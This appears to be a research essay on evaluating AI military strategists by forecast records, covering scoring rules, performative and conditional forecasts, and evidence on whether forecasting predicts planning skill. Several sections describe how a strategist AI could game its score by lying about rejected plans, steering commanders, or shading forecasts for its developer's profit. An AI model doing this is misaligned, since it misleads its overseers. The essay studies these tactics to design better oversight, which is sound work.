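Chen and colleagues also describe asking one expert for a recommendation and paying that expert a share of the resulting profit. An expert who receives 1% of the value of success has 12 times as much to gain from plan A as from plan B. The commander can then always follow the recommendation, without any random draws.

The expert's pay would no longer depend on the accuracy of its probabilities, though, and the commander may need those to decide how many troops to hold in reserve. When a plan can only succeed or fail, an evaluator can reward both accuracy and success by subtracting 1 from the Brier score whenever the chosen plan succeeds. An honest forecast of p then has an expected score of

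p(1 − p) − p = −p².

Lower scores are still better, so the strategist does better with honest forecasts, which lead to plan A and a score of −0.36, than with the false ones, which lead to plan B and a score of −0.0025. The strategist does best by getting the commander to choose the better plan and accurately forecasting its chance of success. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's proof, because the new score treats success and failure differently.

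*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) extends the idea to outcomes of any value by adding a small proper score to the outcome's value. The score must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two plans, so that the strategist never gains by recommending a more predictable plan over a better one. The evaluator therefore has to know the smallest such difference in advance.

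Either version requires someone to value outcomes, for example by deciding how many casualties a town is worth. More importantly for a track record, the score depends on winning, so it has the same problems as a campaign record.

### Forecasting something the army will observe anyway

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose scoring forecasts of a proxy, which is something the decision-maker will observe whichever option they choose. For military plans, the proxy might be a scouting report. The strategist would forecast what scouts will report about each plan's route, and the commander would choose a plan after the scouts return.

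Suppose scouts send back a favorable report two-thirds of the time if a plan would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. Wang and Pfeiffer used the same odds in their simulations. Plan A then has a 53.3% chance of a favorable report and plan B has a 35% chance. The commander can work backward from those forecasts to the plans' 60% and 5% chances of success, and then always choose the better plan. Both forecasts are scored, and the choice of plan doesn't affect either score.

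The proxy makes differences in skill harder to see. The 55-point difference between the plans shrank to 18 points in the scouting forecasts. Disagreements between strategists shrink by the same factor of three, so the evaluator would need about nine times as many forecasts to tell two strategists apart.

The commander also has to know how closely the proxy tracks success. Scouts can report that a bridge is standing, but not how the adversary will respond once the army crosses it.

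### Making two strategists compete

Hudson solves this by scoring two strategists against each other. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, so a more predictable plan helps both equally and neither gains from steering the commander toward it.

Suppose the commander goes by the more optimistic forecast for each plan, and both strategists give the false forecasts from the example. The commander picks plan B and the strategists tie. If one strategist changes its forecast for plan A to an honest 60%, the army follows plan A, and the honest strategist beats its rival by an expected 0.31. Each strategist therefore has a reason to expose the lie. In Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated environment, training models to compete this way could even remove manipulation they had already learned.

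Hudson's proof assumes that both strategists know the true probabilities. If they don't, a strategist can again gain by steering the commander toward a plan that its rival misjudges, as the expert did with solar energy. A commander who trusts the more optimistic forecast will also tend to choose plans that one strategist has overestimated. With exactly two strategists, the commander can average their forecasts instead. But if both are built on the same language model, they may well make the same mistake, and neither will correct it.

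### When the forecaster has a stake in the decision

So far we have assumed that the strategist cares only about its score, but its developer may also care about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor will hold a ceremony there if rain is likely and in the park if it isn't, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

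Suppose an army will buy interceptors if its strategist puts the chance of a missile attack above 40%, and the same company makes both the strategist and the interceptors. If the strategist's actual estimate is 35%, reporting 41% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0036. A proper scoring rule gives little protection here because the penalty for a small lie is so slight that even a modest profit on the interceptors could outweigh it.

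Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for whatever it loses when the decision goes against it, and then applying a proper score. If the army decided not to buy the interceptors, it would pay the company what the company would have earned by selling them. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but only if the army knows how much the company stands to gain.

If the army's estimate of that gain is wrong, the army can at best limit how far the strategist distorts its forecast. An uncompensated gain worth 0.01 on the Brier scale could make it worthwhile to shift a forecast by up to 10 percentage points, because that shift worsens the expected score by 0.1² = 0.01. Boutilier shows that the army can tighten such limits by penalizing errors more heavily near the threshold where its decision changes. Avoiding strategists sold by companies that profit from the decision would be simpler.

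### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also change the event it predicts, because people react to the forecast. Suppose the commander reinforces a port whenever the strategist puts the chance of an attack above 50%, and the adversary attacks only if the port has no reinforcements. Any forecast above 50% prevents the attack, and any other forecast leads to it, so no forecast can be accurate. A forecast of 90% prevents the attack and scores 0.81. The best possible score is 0.25, which the strategist gets by saying exactly 50% and letting the attack happen.

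A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an event whose probability moves part of the way toward the forecast. Suppose a besieged garrison has a 70% chance of surrendering, and a public forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way toward the announced number. By Chan's formula, the strategist gets its best expected score by forecasting 80%. This raises the chance of surrender only to 72.5%, but the expected score improves from 0.21 to 0.205 because the outcome is more certain.

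*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. It calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. In the surrender example, the honest forecast is 70%. The paper proves that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a different forecast more than the honest one, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

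The error depends on the forecast's influence, which is how far the event's probability moves for each point of change in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is off by no more than its influence times its distance from 50%. In the surrender example, that is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points, exactly the gap between 80% and 72.5%. If the evaluator is confident that a 90% forecast's influence is below 0.05, its influence should account for at most two points of error.

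For questions with two possible outcomes, an evaluator who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can design a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the penalties become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. They prove that every rule that achieves such small errors is uneven in this way, so a strategist trained on one might become very accurate at some probabilities and much less so at others.

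With three or more outcomes, such as whether an adversary will attack, negotiate or wait, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is small, the error grows at least in proportion to the influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and Brier scoring, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

Even an honest forecast may be one of several that would come true. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, so the system gains nothing by choosing the one that makes a run less likely.

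Developers can avoid some of this by training a model to fit the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts, without rewarding it for influencing those outcomes. A model trained this way tends to settle on honest forecasts. But the incentive to influence outcomes returns if developers then choose among finished models by their scores.

### What conditional forecasts can fix

In the port example, the strategist could give two forecasts instead of one: a 100% chance of attack without reinforcements and a 0% chance with them. Both are accurate, and the commander can see that reinforcing the port will save it. Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate forecast always exists if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. This condition holds when only the commander sees the forecasts, but it may not hold if the adversary has a spy on the commander's staff,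 because a leaked forecast could change the adversary's plans directly.

The strategist may have no reason to state an accurate forecast even when one is available. If it gives two conditional forecasts, it can again lie about the action it doesn't want the commander to take, as in the example of plans A and B. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules don't, in general, prevent this.

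They suggest rewarding results and also removing the part of the score that comes from the event's own unpredictability. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, and the part to remove is q(1 − q). If an evaluator scored only (p − q)², an accurate forecast would get a zero for any plan, so the strategist would gain nothing by steering the commander toward a predictable failure. The strategist still wouldn't lose anything by lying about the rejected plan.

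The evaluator doesn't know q but can estimate (p − q)² from repeated events. Suppose the strategist gives each convoy on a certain route a 60% chance of arriving safely, and five out of ten arrive. The estimate is

(0.5 − 0.6)² − (0.5 × 0.5)/9 = −0.018.

A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many estimates will be correct. The method needs at least two results for each action, under similar conditions. That is feasible for convoys, patrols and drone flights, but not for invasions, because nobody can repeatedly invade the same country under the same conditions.

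### Which forecasts should count

The safest approach is to count only forecasts that the strategist cannot use to change the outcome. The evaluator can ask about wars the army has no part in, or about events too close for anyone to react to. Boeken and colleagues note that some forecasters used short horizons for Covid-19 so that new public health measures would not have time to change the results.

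For events that the strategist's own side can affect, the evaluator can seal the forecasts, storing them where nobody who could act on them can read them until the outcome is known. A strategist that also gives advice can still influence the outcome. It could persuade the commander to adopt a plan, then correctly predict in a sealed forecast that the plan will fail. The evaluator should therefore wait until the commander has committed to a plan before asking for a forecast about it, and should count that forecast only if someone else proposed the plan.

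| Forecast | Should it count toward the record? |
|---|---|
| An event in a war that the army has no part in | Yes, if the forecast stays private |
| An adversary move that the strategist's advice could not affect | Yes, if sealed |
| The result of a plan, after the commander has committed to it | Yes, if sealed and someone else proposed the plan |
| The result of a plan, before the commander chooses | Only if the commander chooses at random and the evaluator weights the scores |
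| The result of a rejected plan | No, because there is no outcome to compare it with |
| A warning that the commander acted on | No, because the response may have changed the outcome |

Sealing every forecast would keep warnings from the commanders who need them. A compromise is to seal a random tenth of the forecasts and score only those. If the strategist doesn't know which ones the evaluator will seal, it does best by stating what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. In the port example, it would say that an attack is certain. Nine times out of ten, the commander would read the warning and save the port, and the strategist would not lose points when no attack came. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a similar, older idea of asking AI systems to predict worlds that their predictions cannot influence.

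One warning in ten would still go unread, which is acceptable if the subject is next month's grain exports but not if it is a missile attack. However, an evaluator who never seals the most serious warnings will have no reliable scores for them.

These exclusions barely slow the growth of a forecast record based on the world's 65 active conflicts, because most armies are involved in only a few of them. But they make the record much less relevant, because they remove most forecasts of how an adversary will respond to the strategist's own moves, which a planner most needs to get right. The evaluator can still test some of those forecasts in simulated wars by replaying a game with each plan.

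## When a better forecaster should be a better planner

A commander can move a reserve brigade to a port that the adversary may attack next week. Moving it weakens another sector, so this causes some loss even if no attack comes. The table gives the total loss in each case, in arbitrary units.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | 50 | 30 |
| Wait | 120 | 0 |

An attack causes a loss of at least 50 whatever the commander does, so that 50 doesn't affect the decision. Failing to reinforce before an attack adds 70 to the loss, and reinforcing when no attack comes causes a loss of 30. The commander should therefore reinforce if the probability of an attack is above 30/(30 + 70), or 30%.

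To choose well, the commander needs a forecast on the right side of 30%, and a more accurate forecaster should provide one more often. This is the best theoretical reason to expect good forecasters to be good planners, and a theorem supports it.

### What a proper score has to do with decisions

Call the commander's threshold t, and scale the losses so that the two possible errors add up to 1. A needless reinforcement then costs t, and a missed attack costs 1 − t. Let ℓₜ(p, x) be the loss to a commander who follows the forecast p when the outcome is x. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score can be written as

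S(p, x) = ∫₀¹ ℓₜ(p, x) w(t) dt,

where w(t) is the weight the score gives to decisions with threshold t. A proper score is thus a weighted total of the losses from act-or-wait decisions. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the formula to work by Shuford and others in 1966. They credit Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) with recognizing that it adds up decisions with different costs.

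The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. For example, a large group of commanders might have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100% and all receive a forecast of 60%. If the attack comes, the 40% with thresholds above 60% have not reinforced and lose 0.2 on average, so the average loss across the whole group is 0.08. Doubling that gives the Brier score of 0.16, or (1 − 0.6)². If no attack comes, the other 60% have reinforced needlessly and lose 0.3 on average. The group's average loss is then 0.18, and doubling it gives the Brier score of 0.36, or 0.6².

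Commanders in this group lose 0.01 less per decision on average by following a strategist with an edge of 0.02. At the port, where the two errors add up to 100 units, this saves one unit per decision on average.

The log score has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0% and 100%, so it stresses decisions in which one error is far worse than the other. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin" (quoted in Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right weights depend on which decisions a person expects to face and how much is at stake in them. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% risk of a house fire affects how much he would pay for insurance, but the difference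 between one in a million and one in ten million does not.

The weights don't matter if following one forecaster leads to a lower average loss at every threshold. That forecaster scores better under every proper score and is the better adviser for every commander facing this kind of decision. Dimitriadis and colleagues check for this by plotting average loss against the threshold. They found that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's day-ahead forecasts of solar flares were better than the Korean Space Weather Agency's for every use. An evaluator can draw the same plot from any forecast record. If two strategists' curves cross, each is the better adviser for some commanders.

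Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, use rough estimates from tournament results to illustrate what better forecasting could be worth. To catch 84% of real threats, a decision-maker relying on ordinary forecasters would have to accept false alarms in 67% of the cases without a threat, compared with 50% for one relying on superforecasters. Tetlock and his coauthors regard accuracy as the forecaster's job and choosing the threshold for an alarm as the policymaker's.

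The argument also covers choices among several plans. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows how to turn virtually any decision problem into a proper score. The evaluator works out which plan would be best if the forecast were correct, then scores the forecast by the loss that plan would have produced given what actually happened. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves the converse, that every proper score comes from some decision problem.

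### When the score counts the wrong decisions

A commander acts on one threshold at a time, while the Brier score averages over all possible thresholds. With a threshold of 30%, as at the port, a large forecasting error can be harmless while a small one leads to the wrong decision.

| True probability | Forecast | Expected addition to the Brier score | Expected addition to the commander's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
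| 60% | 90% | 0.09 | 0, because the commander reinforces either way |
| 35% | 25% | 0.01 | 0.05, because the commander wrongly waits |

A strategist that made only the second error would look much more accurate than one that made only the first, but it would give worse advice. The 0.05 is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) uses this fact to put an upper limit on the loss that inaccurate forecasts can cause. If a strategist's errors add 0.01 to its Brier score on average, following it cannot add more than √0.01, or 0.1, to the average loss at any one threshold, which would be 10 units at the port. To guarantee no more than one unit, the errors would have to add no more than 0.0001, and an evaluator could not confirm this without knowing the true probabilities.

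Weather forecasters have seen this problem in practice. *Decisions decisions* compares a single detailed forecast from the European weather center ECMWF with a set of many forecasts, which provides probabilities. People would have decided better from long-run averages than from the single forecast if protection was very cheap or very expensive relative to the damage it would prevent. When there are more than two possible outcomes, accuracy and value are even less closely related. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* illustrates this with a fruit grower choosing among three responses to three kinds of night.

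Flores and colleagues found a medical case in which the model with the worse Brier score had the lower average loss over the range of thresholds that doctors consider. Doctors disagree about whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen when a woman's risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model adjusted to focus on the 2% threshold had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the unadjusted model's 0.0263. But over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the adjusted model's average loss was 18% lower.

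A yes-or-no question also leaves out how bad the event would be. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, tells of a trader who predicted that the market would rise but had bet on a fall. This was consistent, because a rise was more likely but a fall could be very large. Similarly, a strategist could correctly give an offensive a 90% chance of gaining ground and still be right to advise against it, if failure would leave an army encircled.

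A threshold can allow for such losses if the commander knows how large they will be. Taleb objects that events such as wars have no typical size. He gives the example of a distribution as unequal as land ownership when a fifth of the people own 80% of the land. If war deaths followed that distribution, wars with at least 10,000 deaths would average more than 70,000. A strategist could perfectly forecast the chance that a war would pass 10,000 deaths, and its commander could still badly underestimate the expected toll.

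Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasts of such extremes need different methods. They recommend asking for probabilities across the whole range of outcomes and choosing scores that reflect what the decision-maker values. They concede that nobody has tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters work for rare catastrophes. They also see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer.

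### Weighting the score toward a commander's thresholds

An evaluator who knows roughly which thresholds matter can ignore the others. If a commander's thresholds lie between 20% and 40%, the evaluator raises every forecast below 20% to 20% and lowers every forecast above 40% to 40%, then compares strategists by their Brier scores as usual. In the earlier example, both the 90% forecast and the true 60% become 40%, so the harmless error disappears, while the forecast of 25% still adds 0.01.

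Simply multiplying the Brier score for forecasts in the important range would be a mistake, because the result is not a proper score. If the evaluator doubled the penalty for forecasts between 20% and 40%, a strategist that estimated the risk at 35% would have an expected score of 0.455 for reporting that figure, and could improve it to about 0.231 by reporting 41%.

Even the correct version gives a strategist no reason to distinguish 50% from 95%, since both become 40%. This matters if the commander later faces a decision with a higher threshold. Sharma therefore keeps some weight on every threshold and adds more where decisions are likely. If several sets of thresholds are plausible, Sharma chooses the weights that give the best worst-case guarantee. In Sharma's simulations, models trained with these weights were not consistently better than models trained with ordinary scores, so the guarantee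 does not ensure better forecasts.

Evaluators can also weight the scores for forecasts of quantities. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) breaks these scores into losses at different decision thresholds, so an evaluator could give more weight to errors about whether a missile attack will be large enough to overwhelm a base's defenses.

Fewer questions provide useful evidence when the range of thresholds is narrower. At a single threshold of 30%, a question helps compare two strategists only if one forecast is above 30% and the other is below. If the true probability on those questions is 40%, the evaluator needs about 150 of them to identify the better adviser by the same 5% and 80% standards as before. If the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of 30% in one of every five questions, the evaluator needs about 740 independent questions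 in all.

### When someone has to invent the plan

The organizers of a forecasting tournament write the questions, but a planner has to think of the possible actions before anyone can estimate how likely each is to succeed.

Suppose a staff has two plans for crossing a river, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 40% chance. A perfect forecaster would recommend the second. A less accurate strategist, whose forecasts are all 10 points too high or too low, might suggest a third plan, a night landing downstream, that has a 70% chance. The perfect forecaster would have the better Brier score, but the army would do better with the strategist that suggested the landing.

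Forecasting becomes more valuable as the number of plans to choose from grows. If the plans' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, someone choosing at random will average 50% however many plans there are. A perfect forecaster would average 67% with two plans and 91% with ten. A strong forecaster could therefore be a strong planner if a human staff or another AI system supplied plenty of good plans, but it would add nothing if it received only one.

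Choosing among many plans is a harder test than answering ordinary questions, because the plan with the highest forecast is often one that the strategist has overestimated. Imagine ten plans that each have a 40% chance of success, and a strategist whose forecasts are typically off by 15 points, as often too low as too high. If it recommended the plan with the highest forecast, that forecast would average about 63%, which is 23 points too high, even though the strategist would show no general bias toward optimism on questions that someone else chose.

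Asking strategists to write some of the questions would partly test this ability. An evaluator could ask each one to list what the adversary might do next month, then check which lists included the move it actually made. That would show whether a strategist can think of the enemy's options, though not whether it can find good ones for its own side.

### When the plan changes the probabilities

The theorem applies only if the commander's action does not affect the event. Levinstein states this assumption, and it is reasonable for his example of carrying an umbrella, which does not change the chance of rain. A military planner needs forecasts conditional on each action, because reinforcing a port may deter an attack or provoke one.

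Using the losses from the port example, the 30% rule can now give the wrong answer in either direction.

| Chance of attack if the commander waits | Chance if the commander reinforces | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1% | 33.6 | 30.2 |
| 35% | 70% | 42.0 | 44.0 |

In the first row, the risk is below 30%, but the commander should reinforce because reinforcing would almost eliminate it. In the second row, the risk is above 30%, but the commander should wait because reinforcing would double it. The outcome tests only the forecast for the chosen action, so even an honest strategist can have an excellent record and still give bad advice.

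Such errors can last indefinitely. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes games in which every player chooses the best action given its beliefs and never sees anything that contradicts them. The players can still be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. For example, an army might believe that sending patrols across a border river would start a war, when the adversary would ignore them. It sends no patrols, correctly forecasts a quiet border every week, and never discovers its mistake.

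Mistakes that lead to action are easier to discover than mistakes that lead to inaction. In economic policy, *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) points out that a government with a false belief about how people will respond may adopt a bad policy and get evidence against the belief from the results, but gets no such evidence if the belief persuades it to leave a policy alone. A forecast record should therefore be better at exposing a reckless strategist than a needlessly cautious one.

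An evaluator can partly address this by asking about responses to unusual moves in other countries' conflicts, such as whether a government will recall its ambassador if its neighbor closes the airspace between them. The strategist has no influence over whether the neighbor does so. But if the condition is met in only one of every 20 questions, the evaluator would need 20 times as many questions to score the same number of forecasts. The results may also be a poor guide to moves that everyone has avoided, since governments usually try the moves they expect to work.

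Small, reversible moves by the strategist's own side provide more direct evidence. The army at the river could ask several strategists to forecast the response to a single patrol, then send the patrol. This would test their beliefs about patrols but not about an invasion.

Knowing what the adversary wants may help where no such test is possible. *Payoff information and self confirming equilibrium* studies players who use information about their opponents' payoffs to judge how they would respond to moves not yet made. A belief that the adversary would start a war over one patrol is hard to defend if the adversary would lose far more from the war than it could gain. This approach is limited because outsiders often misjudge what a government values.

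### When the adversary randomizes

An adversary can attack through a northern or a southern mountain pass, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. This is a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If the adversary decides by tossing a coin, the best possible forecast is 50%. Every strategist that knows this and reports it honestly will score exactly 0.25, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart.

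Some of these strategists may be much worse planners than others. One always guards the north, while another chooses at random. Against the coin-tossing adversary, each guards the right pass half the time, so even their results would be the same. But once the adversary notices the first strategist's habit, it can attack through the south every time and always win. It would still win only half the time against the second. The second strategist's advantage is its unpredictability, which an evaluator could see only by testing both against an adversary that adapts.

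When the stakes are unequal, even a perfect forecast can lead to a bad plan. Suppose the defender loses 3 points if the northern pass falls and 1 point if the southern pass falls. The defender does best by guarding the north 75% of the time, which limits the average loss to 0.75 points whichever pass the adversary attacks. The adversary does best by attacking the north only 25% of the time. A strategist could forecast that 25% correctly and conclude that it should always guard the south, where most attacks come. The adversary could then switch to the north and inflict a loss of 3 points every time.

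Tournaments tend to leave out questions that nobody can answer better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of whether the S&P 500 stock index will rise or fall tomorrow. Leaving out such questions makes sense when comparing forecasters, but a planner must still plan for an adversary that has made itself unpredictable.

Many real adversaries probably have habits that a good forecaster could find. If this one attacks the north 60% of the time, a strategist that knows this could guard the north and choose the right pass 60% of the time instead of 50%, at least until the adversary noticed. If the passes are equally valuable, that means ten more successful defenses in every hundred battles. The strategist's Brier score would be only 0.01 better on average than that of a 50% forecast, because the score squares the ten-point advantage. An evaluator would need about 590 independent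 questions to detect that difference.

### When the inference holds

A forecasting score is the strongest evidence of planning skill when the same decision recurs with known, fixed options. For example, an air base commander might decide every evening whether to disperse the aircraft in case of a missile attack that night. If the aircraft move after dark and the adversary cannot see them, the decision does not affect the chance of an attack that night. The evaluator can ask the commander how likely an attack would plausibly have to be to justify dispersal, and weight the score toward those probabilities.

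If those thresholds are spread evenly between 5% and 15%, and the losses from the two errors add up to 100 units, an advantage of 0.002 on the restricted score would reduce the average loss by one unit a night. This assumes that the strategist's recommendations follow from its own forecasts, which needs to be tested experimentally.

If the strategist has to choose among several plans, its record also has to show that it can accurately forecast what would happen under each one, including plans the army would normally reject. Inferring planning skill from forecasting skill is safest when other people propose the plans. If the strategist proposes them, the evaluator has to test separately whether it can find good plans and whether it overestimates its favorites.

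If an adversary studies the strategist, the evaluator also needs evidence that the strategist's choices are hard to exploit. Planning a campaign usually requires all of these abilities at once, so a good forecasting score is much weaker evidence that the strategist can do it well than that it can make the nightly decision at the air base well.

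## What the evidence says about forecasting and planning skill

An army that picks an AI strategist by its forecasts assumes that better forecasters are usually better planners. The validity correlation, the correlation across strategists between forecasting accuracy and planning skill, measures how far this is true. Ranking strategists by their forecasts would also rank them perfectly as planners if the correlation were 1, but would do no better than chance if it were 0.

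Wars are too rare for anyone to calculate the correlation between forecasting and planning skill from real campaigns. The nearest evidence comes from firms, machines that learn to control movement, and language models that play simple games.

### Firms and markets

Companies regularly forecast and plan, and there are enough of them to compare. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed surveys of more than 20,000 British firms from 2017 and 2020. Managers forecast the growth of GDP and of their own sales. Their answers to 12 questions about how they monitored performance, set targets and rewarded staff gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1.

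Better-managed firms made more accurate forecasts. Firms at the 90th percentile for management had smaller errors than firms at the 10th, by 0.28 percentage points for GDP growth (about 5% of the average error) and 3.46 points for sales growth (about 20%). Both links remained statistically significant after Bloom and colleagues controlled for industry, location, size, age, ownership and managers' education, although the GDP link roughly halved.

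The sales result is larger but harder to interpret, because a firm can influence its own sales. A well-run firm might forecast 5% growth and then push its sales staff until it gets there, much as a strategist could make its own forecasts come true. No ordinary firm can do this with GDP, so the GDP result is a better test of forecasting. It shows only a small advantage for good managers.

Firms that forecast more accurately also did better afterward. Those with larger errors about their own sales had slower growth in jobs and profits and were less likely to survive until 2022. Those with larger errors about GDP also had slower job growth and lower survival, but their profit growth was not significantly slower. Some of this probably reflects bad luck. A firm that unexpectedly loses its main customer will have both a large forecast error and a poor year, however good its managers are.

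Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate cause from effect. Good management may lead to better forecasts, better forecasts may lead to better decisions, or something else, such as better data, may improve both. An army that only wants to choose among existing strategists can use the link between forecasting and management whatever its cause. But the cause matters once developers start training systems to forecast in order to win contracts, because that training might not improve the systems' planning.

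The management score is also an imperfect measure of planning skill. Firms score higher if they track targets and act on them, but a firm can do both and still enter the wrong market.

Evidence from financial forecasting is less encouraging. In 1991, the economists Gordon Leitch and J. Ernest Tanner compared interest-rate forecasts by the profits a trader would have made using them. The usual measures of forecast error had little relation to those profits, which depended more on whether a forecast got the direction of change right, since a trader mainly needs to know whether to buy or sell.

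### Machines that predict before they act

Some real and simulated robots learn a model that predicts what each possible action will lead to, then choose the action with the best predicted result. These predictions are conditional forecasts, which a strategist would also have to make, and researchers can measure both the model's accuracy and the robot's success over thousands of trials.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 models to balance a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 to make a simulated animal run. On data from expert performances, models that predicted the next moment more accurately tended to earn higher rewards. On data covering the full range of possible situations, there was no clear trend. One likely reason is that a machine that keeps the pole upright rarely needs to predict what happens once it is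 falling. An evaluator should therefore ask forecasting questions about the kinds of situations a strategist's plans are likely to lead to.

Lambert and colleagues then took one good pole-balancing model and altered it to perform badly, while penalizing any loss of predictive accuracy. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The model's average reward fell from 176 to 98, while its accuracy on the test data improved slightly. The experiment shows that a model with a good prediction score can still perform badly, but not how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers were deliberately looking for such a failure.

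A later survey of 46 papers on this problem, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), calls the relationship between prediction and performance "highly nuanced." Several 2026 studies help explain why.

Some forecasting errors don't affect which plan is chosen. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), researchers had robots carry out 30 candidate movements for each object-moving task and compared the predicted results with the real ones. About half of the squared prediction error was common to all the candidates for a task, so it did not change which one looked best. Similarly, a strategist that overestimated every plan's chance of success by ten percentage points would still recommend the right one. The remaining error substantially affected the ranking. The typical rank correlation between predicted and real results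 was 0.53, and in 29% of cases it was below 0.3.

Other errors are small but can decide the outcome. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes an agent that had to work out which of two goals was active. When the researchers added noise to that one fact, the agent reached the right goal in 197 of 240 trials, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in eight. Its total prediction error did not predict which trials would fail. A military equivalent would be a strategist that forecasts fuel, weather and troop movements well but is wrong about which city the enemy is trying to take.

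Accuracy over one step can also be a poor guide to longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model that had to navigate between two rooms. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner. But three versions is a very small sample, and the versions also differed in how much of the past they could use.

Accuracy still matters when the differences are large. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026), strongly damping a model's response increased its prediction error and reduced its success in all nine settings. Among models with similar errors, success still differed, but neither kind of model was consistently better. *FF-JEPA* (2026) also reports mixed results. The model with the lowest prediction error was the most successful by a wide margin on one set of tasks, but the model with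 the worst predictions came second on another.

The link between forecasting and planning skill was especially weak in a test of language-model agents doing tasks in text-based worlds. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compared agents trained to predict what they would observe next with agents trained on mismatched observations. The mismatched training reduced prediction accuracy by 15% to 62%, but the groups' first-attempt success rates differed by less than three percentage points.

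A measure designed for planning can predict a planner's success much better than general accuracy can. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) introduces one called the "plannable range", which researchers can calculate before a machine acts. On seven of eight new tasks, it correctly predicted whether a planner would succeed at least 95% of the time or at most 30% of the time. This is a reason to score strategists on how well they rank alternative plans, as well as on their average Brier score.

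It also matters what a strategist is asked to predict. In 2017, DeepMind compared two networks that played the board game Go, one trained on human experts' games and the other, AlphaGo Zero, trained by playing against itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero played much better. Testing strategists on how well they predict experienced generals' decisions might therefore penalize one that had found a better strategy.

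### Language models that play games

A language model in a strategic game has to estimate what its opponent will do and then choose a good response. Researchers can test these two abilities separately, and recent studies show that a model may have one without the other.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in two-player games with two actions, A and B. Each model received a table of payoffs and the moves so far. Its opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer. The researchers decoded an estimate of that probability from the model's internal activity and calculated the best action given that estimate.

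Taking that action would have improved the model's payoff in about 95% of 1,000 games. Llama's own choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on the decoded estimate would have achieved nearly all the rest. The 95% counts even small gains, and a model that sometimes picks the worse action can almost always gain by never picking it. But the conclusion held when Sobotka and colleagues considered only each model's most likely action. It also held for the estimates the models stated in words, which are closer to what a forecast record would contain.

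Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but it was much less reliable when B was better. Swapping the order of the options did not remove the bias. An AI strategist's forecasts would not reveal a bias toward whichever plan the staff had labeled "Plan A."

The gap between forecasts and actions was smaller in a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. Acting on its stated estimate would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. A military campaign offers far more than three options, so a strategist that acts sensibly on its forecasts in simple games may not do so in war.

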